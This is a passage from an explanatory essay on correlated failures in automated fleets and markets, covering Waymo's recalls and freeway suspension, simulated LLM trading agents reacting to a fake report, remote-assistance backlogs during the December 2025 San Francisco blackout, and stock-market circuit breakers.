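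Waymo began updating the cars on 16 June and had finished by 29 June. The cars all had the fault because they shared the same software, but this also meant that Waymo had to develop only one replacement. Recalls of privately owned cars take much longer, and some owners never respond.

But the problem returned. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. In one case, three Waymos entered a construction closure on Highway 101. In another, a Waymo tried to pass police officers who were weaving across the lanes to slow traffic. *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* (Hogan) observes that human drivers would stay behind the police car even if they had never seen this before.

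On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) quotes the department's finding of "recurring incursions" into construction zones despite earlier corrective action. Waymo then suspended freeway driving nationwide. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company had offered freeway trips in five of its 13 operating areas.

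Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November, each covering 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet. One concerned junctions where police direct traffic by hand, and Waymo had completed an update for it on 6 November. The other concerned closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on a repair, as Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports. The cars stay off freeways until the repair is ready.

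Every car had the fault, but very few showed it on any given day because most never met the situation that triggers it. Cars that reached the same closure on the same day tended to fail together. The suspension affected far more cars at once than the fault did. If a Waymo enters a closed lane at roadworks near San Francisco, a passenger in Phoenix may lose a freeway ride, whereas police who catch a human driver doing the same stop only that driver. Withdrawing the cars was reasonable, since each might have made the same mistake, but it means that a fleet's reliability depends on its worst recurring fault as well as its average record. Waymo reports 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers have, but nobody could have predicted the suspension from that figure.

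An update also spreads an inadequate fix as quickly as a good one. Claims Journal reports that federal investigators are examining whether an update in late 2025 failed to stop Waymos from passing school buses with flashing red lights. Most of the violations occurred after Waymo said it had deployed the fix.

### Ways to keep failures apart

Wang and Saxena changed one feature of their simulated agents at a time, which gives some idea of how much different remedies would help. The table shows the share of runs that crashed after the fake report.

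| Change to the agents | 200 agents | 400 agents |
|---|---|---|
| None (all follow DeepSeek) | 92% | 100% |
| Equal numbers follow each of the three models | 92% | 100% |
| Instructions describe five types of investor | 4% | 100% |
| Only half of the agents see the report | 0% | 100% |
| Each agent splits its sale into four orders | 0% | 100% |
| Each agent has its own decision cycle, from 1 to 10 minutes | 0% | 13% |

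Mixing models made no difference here because all three models sold on the report. It helped when a crash began elsewhere. The price fell 12.8% with the mixture and 17.3% with DeepSeek alone, because a third of the agents in the mixture followed Luna and ignored the price. Mixing therefore helps only if the models respond differently to the event.

The variance formula limits how much mixing models can help. Ross and colleagues divide the variance of an agent's remainder into a part shared by agents with the same model, a part shared by all agents because of their surroundings, and a part unique to the agent. Suppose these are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7. A large crowd of copies then has a floor of 0.3. Dividing the crowd equally among *K* unrelated models lowers the floor to 0.1 + 0.2/*K*, which is 0.2 for two models and 0.14 for five. Adding more models can't lower it below 0.1, because the agents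 still share the same surroundings. In Ross and colleagues' simulated market, the surroundings mattered mostly because all the agents started with the same holdings and ran out of cash or shares at about the same time.

Capable models from different companies also have much in common, and language models are poor at making different choices from one another, even when doing so would benefit them. Their owners have little reason to diversify. As in the hiring example, a firm that gives up the best program takes the loss itself, while its rivals get most of the benefit. Ross and colleagues suggest that regulators measure correlation across whole populations of agents, as well as testing each model.

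*Separate information* raises the number of agents needed for a crash. When only half of the agents saw the report, 200 agents no longer caused a crash, but 400 still did. Requiring a second source before acting removed the agents' effect completely as long as the check worked. If the check failed for half of 400 agents, for example because one outlet had copied another, 88% of runs crashed. Separating information also has a drawback, because prices tracked value better when many agents read the same accurate information.

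*Staggered updates* limit how many agents receive a new fault before somebody notices it. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update and withdrew it 78 minutes later. By then the update had crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand. CrowdStrike then said it would release such updates in stages.

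A trial on a few machines would have revealed that fault within minutes. Waymo's fault was much harder to catch. Eight incidents in 37 days among 4,488 cars is about one for every 21,000 days of driving by a single car. If Waymo had first tried the software on 1% of its fleet, it would have waited more than a year, on average, to see one incident. The wait would be shorter if the trial used only cars that drive on freeways. Staggering an update also leaves the remaining cars on the old software for longer, which is a drawback if the update fixes something dangerous.

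*Limits on exposure* reduce the damage without requiring agents to differ. In the simulated market, one rule stopped an agent from trading once it had lost 3% of the value of a full position. With 400 agents, this rule reduced the average fall in price after the fake report from 9.6% to 3.6%. A rule that froze the agents' new orders after any sharp fall in price reduced the average fall to 1.1%.

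Depending on its design, a limit can turn a common response into a cascade. Many investors protect themselves with a *stop-loss*, which sells a position when the loss reaches a set level. When the agents had the same 3% stop-loss, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 tests, because each wave of sales pushed more agents past their limit.

A city could limit the share of its road traffic that depends on any one company's software. Dividing robotaxis among four companies would help if a fault stopped only one company's cars. It would help much less if all four relied on the same map supplier or mobile network, so the limit would have to apply to whatever the fleets share.

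## Remote helpers, trading halts and the people who remain

The cars in a robotaxi fleet share a small group of human helpers as well as their software. In *remote assistance*, a car sends a question to a remote agent, and the car's software can accept or reject the agent's advice. The agents don't watch the cars continuously or steer them. In February 2026, about 70 agents were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026).

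Waymo isn't unusual in using remote helpers. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, covers seven American companies, all of which use them. Tesla's helpers can even drive a car themselves at up to 10 miles per hour. Automated markets also keep people in reserve to supervise the programs and restart trading after a halt. One person can look after many machines as long as the machines need help at different times.

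### Fifty helpers and 150 questions a minute

Suppose each car in a fleet of 3,000 asks for help once every two and a half hours on average, which makes 20 requests a minute. Fifty helpers who each clear two requests a minute can handle 100, so they are idle four-fifths of the time, and the company might consider hiring fewer. If the cars run into trouble independently, requests will usually stay between about 10 and 30 a minute, and the chance of their reaching 100 is negligible.

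Then a citywide event raises requests to 150 a minute, or one from each car every 20 minutes. The queue grows by 50 a minute. After half an hour, 1,500 requests are waiting, and a new one waits 15 minutes (1,500 ÷ 100). In practice the queue would level off, but only because much of the fleet would be stopped, and waiting cars send no new requests.

Acting early makes a large difference. After five minutes, 250 requests are waiting, and a new one waits two and a half minutes. Cutting new requests by a third at that point would stop the queue from growing. If the company does nothing for half an hour and demand then drops straight back to 20 a minute, the helpers need another 19 minutes to catch up.

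### The blackout of 20 December 2025

A fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco on a Saturday afternoon. The outage began at 1:09 pm and peaked about two hours later at 130,000 customers (Smart Cities Dive, 2025). Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes requested confirmation from a remote agent and waited for the reply before going.

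The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. The outage also caused a spike in requests for confirmation, which created a backlog and delayed answers, and some stopped cars added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the confirmation step out of caution early in its deployment, and the step had worked in smaller outages.

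Waymo (2026) gave California's Public Utilities Commission a fuller account. The cars had no notable trouble in the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above their usual volume, and at about 5:55 pm the company suspended rides and began parking its cars or calling them back to the depot. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymos drove in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that counted as needing outside help. More than 96% of these ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to fetch the rest. The total includes stops in ordinary congestion, so it overstates the effect of the dark lights. (The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, apparently confusing stops with cars.)

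*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving automated vehicles between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the Saturday before. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended rides, presumably because many cars still had to cross dark junctions to return to base.

Emergency dispatchers also had to wait when they called the hotline for asking Waymo to move a car. They called it 31 times between about 3 and 8 pm and spent more than two and a half hours on these calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Meanwhile, they were handling 40% more emergency calls than on an average day. A disabled Waymo delayed one ambulance by 40 minutes, and another Waymo blocked a unit on its way to a fire.

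The backlog explains the pattern better than the early theories did, but it doesn't explain everything. Firefighters, the first of whom reached the burning substation at 2:20 pm, hours before the surge, had to move a Waymo to let other crews in. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that experts suspected a loss of mobile service. Philip Koopman, a specialist in automated-vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. Elon Musk announced that Tesla's robotaxis had been unaffected, but in San Francisco each of those cars had a human driver on board to help.

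### Robotaxis behind robotaxis

More helpers would have shortened the queue, but the streets might not have cleared proportionally faster. Bryant Walker Smith pointed out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis were blocking others. A company may then have to free cars in a particular order, which is difficult if its system treats each car as independent.

For example, suppose five Waymos stand nose to tail in one lane, each waiting for permission to cross. If helpers take the requests in random order, the first answer has a four-in-five chance of going to a car that can't move, which leaves the queue as long as before. By the time the lane ahead of that car clears, the answer is out of date and the car may have to ask again. Smith, a legal scholar who has studied automated driving for years, has seen poor systems for sorting and assigning requests across the industry, and suggests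 they can make delays grow beyond what a staff shortage would cause.

### What changed afterwards

Waymo mainly tried to reduce the number of questions from its cars. It can now mark a region as having a blackout, which gives cars there the reason for the dark traffic lights. At a city hearing in March 2026, its director of product management, Chinmay Jain, said that these cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark lights, as ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) reports. Staff also get an alert when questions about dark lights suddenly increase. In the invented example, such an alert could cut the wait from 15 minutes to two and a half.

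At the same hearing, Waymo apologised and described a new triage system for operational problems. According to SFCTA, it declined to give the supervisors its ratio of remote operators to cars, although it had published worldwide figures two weeks earlier. It also would not say how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

Marking blackouts doesn't help when vehicles get stuck for other reasons. On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymos got stuck in heavy traffic after a fireworks display in San Francisco's Presidio. Some ran out of power and needed towing, according to ABC7 News' *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026).

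No regulator appears to have published a finding of fault over the December stoppages. The utilities commission asked Waymo what went wrong, but the first proposed decision in that proceeding, Commissioner Matthew Baker's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), covers matters such as exemptions, permits and airports, and has no section on the blackout.

The state's motor vehicle department has done more about emergencies in general. Under rules it adopted on 28 April 2026, companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds. When local officials declare an emergency zone electronically, a company has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations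 establishing oversight and enforcement requirements* (2026).

These rules address the hotline more than the queue of cars waiting for remote help. A company could answer every fire captain's call within ten seconds and still keep a thousand cars waiting, and a boxed-in car can't leave a zone even if it gets the order promptly. San Francisco's agencies had asked for broader rules, under which a company's emergency plans would grow with its fleet and the company would test them in exercises with the city.

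### Ways to stop a market

Exchanges can't have a person check each trade, so their safeguards stop the trading and let people catch up.

A *price band* limits how far a single share's price can move. In the United States, most large companies' shares can't trade more than 5% above or below their average price over the previous five minutes, so a share averaging $100 must stay between $95 and $105. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.

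A *market-wide halt* stops trading in all shares. If the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, American exchanges stop for 15 minutes. They stop again at 13%, and at 20% they close for the day. (The 7% and 13% halts don't apply near the end of the day.)

A *kill switch* cancels one firm's open orders and blocks new ones. The trading firm Knight Capital needed one on 1 August 2012. A technician had failed to copy new software to one of its eight servers, and obsolete code there began sending unwanted orders. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found in its 2013 order against the firm that Knight sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 from customers, and lost over $460 million. Staff were present throughout and tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven working servers, which made it worse. European rules now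 require firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders immediately.

A kill switch can't undo trades, so it would still have left Knight with the shares it had already bought by mistake. Using one also removes a buyer or seller from the market. That hardly matters when one firm malfunctions, but if many firms switch off in response to the same bad news, the remaining traders have nobody to trade with.

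Price bands have a similar weakness, because a pause that makes sense for one share can make others harder to price, much as one stopped robotaxi can keep the next from moving. On 24 August 2015, selling hit much of the American market at the opening, and trading was paused 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds, according to a research note by SEC staff. Many of the pauses were in exchange-traded funds, each of which holds a basket of shares. Market makers work out a fund's value from the prices of its shares. With some of those shares paused or not yet trading, they couldn't do this reliably and were less willing to trade, so the funds' own prices swung and triggered more pauses.

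### Whether halts calm trading

A trading halt gives buyers time to arrive, but the prospect of one can also bring selling forward. If the market is down 4.5% and trading will halt at 5%, an investor who might have waited until tomorrow has a reason to sell now, while they still can. Economists call this the *magnet effect*.

From January 2016, China halted trading for 15 minutes when its main share index fell 5%, and for the rest of the day when it fell 7%. The market hit both limits on 4 January, the first day of trading under the rule. On 7 January it fell 5% within 15 minutes of opening, then reached 7% within a minute or two of trading resuming. The regulator suspended the rule that evening. Investors had other reasons to sell that week, including a falling currency, so it is unclear from this episode how much the rule added to the selling. But the two limits were so close together that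 anyone still holding shares after the first halt could expect to lose the chance to sell within minutes of trading resuming.

Hui Chen and colleagues modelled trading halts in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024). In their model, prices swing more as they approach the limit that triggers a halt, which makes the halt more likely. They found supporting evidence in market data. *The magnet effect of price limits* (Cho, Russell and colleagues, 2003), an earlier study of Taiwan's daily price limits, found that prices rose faster as they neared the upper limit. The evidence for the lower limit was weak, so the study provides little evidence about panic selling.

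American experience is more favourable. The 7% limit halted trading four times in March 2020, and on none of those days did the market's fall reach the next limit of 13%. A working group of exchanges and other market participants concluded in 2021 that the halts had worked as intended and seemed to have calmed trading. Its members had helped to run the system they were judging, and nobody can know how those four days would have gone without a halt. Still, the six percentage points between the first two American limits give investors much less reason to rush to sell than the two points between China's.

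This evidence supports halts that traders can't easily anticipate, such as the five-second pause of 2010, more strongly than fixed limits they can see approaching.

### People without controls

Pedestrians, cyclists and fire crews share the street with robotaxis but can't pause the fleet. In a letter to driverless car developers dated 8 July 2026, the federal road safety regulator described "a clear pattern" of interference with police and other first responders over several months (NHTSA, 2026). Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. The agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases", and called the companies to meetings that month to explain their solutions.

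A firefighter can shout at a human driver to move. With an automated car, according to SFMTA, the crew first tries hand signals. If these don't work, someone talks to the company through the car's external speaker and microphone. If the company can't move the car remotely, it may release the controls so a firefighter can drive it away. Each step occupies a firefighter, and talking to the company depends on the same pool of staff that ran short in December.

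Better recognition of hand signals would help, but a car would also have to determine whether the person signaling has the authority to direct traffic. Hogan asks what a car should do if the person waving it through a red light isn't a police officer. A car that obeys anyone who waves confidently is easy to hijack, but having a remote agent check adds to the queue.

Pedestrians may also change their behaviour. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* (Mecacci, Calvert and Santoni de Sio, 2023) discusses the worry that pedestrians will learn how reliably automated cars stop, and will then step out wherever they like. This follows from the giving-way game, in which going is the better choice if the other side is sure to wait. Stepping out like this is dangerous because even a perfectly attentive car needs distance to brake, and the next car may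 have a human driver.

One proposal is to make automated cars behave more like human drivers, for example by edging forward or revving to discourage people from loitering in front of them. Mecacci and colleagues object that this would mean designing cars to break some traffic laws, which would let engineers decide matters that belong to legislators. Another proposal is to leave difficult encounters to a human driver. Because a robotaxi has no driver, a remote human agent would have to respond before the pedestrian had crossed.

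### Fewer questions or more helpers

The blackout is a good argument for cars that request remote confirmation less often. Waymo maintains that its cars recognised the dead signals in the vast majority of cases, so many of the confirmations probably only made the cars wait longer. A car that can operate without remote help also keeps working if the mobile network fails, as it might in an earthquake.

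Helpers make mistakes too. Federal accident investigators found that a Waymo passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote helper, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey reports. All seven companies assured Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice.

However, removing a question doesn't remove the uncertainty behind it. Suppose cars send helpers 5,000 questions during a blackout, and helpers overrule the car once in every 1,000. Without the questions, five cars would enter a junction when they should have waited, but waiting for answers could leave hundreds of cars standing in the road. Which is worse depends on how often helpers catch real errors and how long the cars wait. No company has published enough data to calculate this, and all seven refused to tell the senator how often their helpers step in.

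Waymo has added human help where its software was weak. In its June 2026 recall over freeway construction zones, it told NHTSA that it had enabled more remote assistance for cars that entered these zones. Even Markey (2026), who wants a federal investigation of remote assistance, wrote that remote helpers may be an important safeguard. Koopman (2026) argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that robotaxis will continue to have remote helpers, and that what matters is whether the car and the helper are acceptably safe together.

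The two cases conflict less if companies sort requests for help by how many cars are likely to send them at once. A collapsed scaffold affects only the few cars that pass it, and a person can look at the picture and suggest a way round. A dark traffic light leads one car to request help on most days and hundreds during a power cut, so cars need a way of dealing with it that works when nobody answers.

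It also matters where a car waits. Smith argues that a car which keeps moving safely or reaches a safe stop while it waits for help should count as highly automated, but that one which pauses in a live lane, where a human driver wouldn't, arguably belongs a level lower. If 1,500 cars waited 15 minutes in junctions rather than at the kerb, they would delay ambulances as well as their own passengers.
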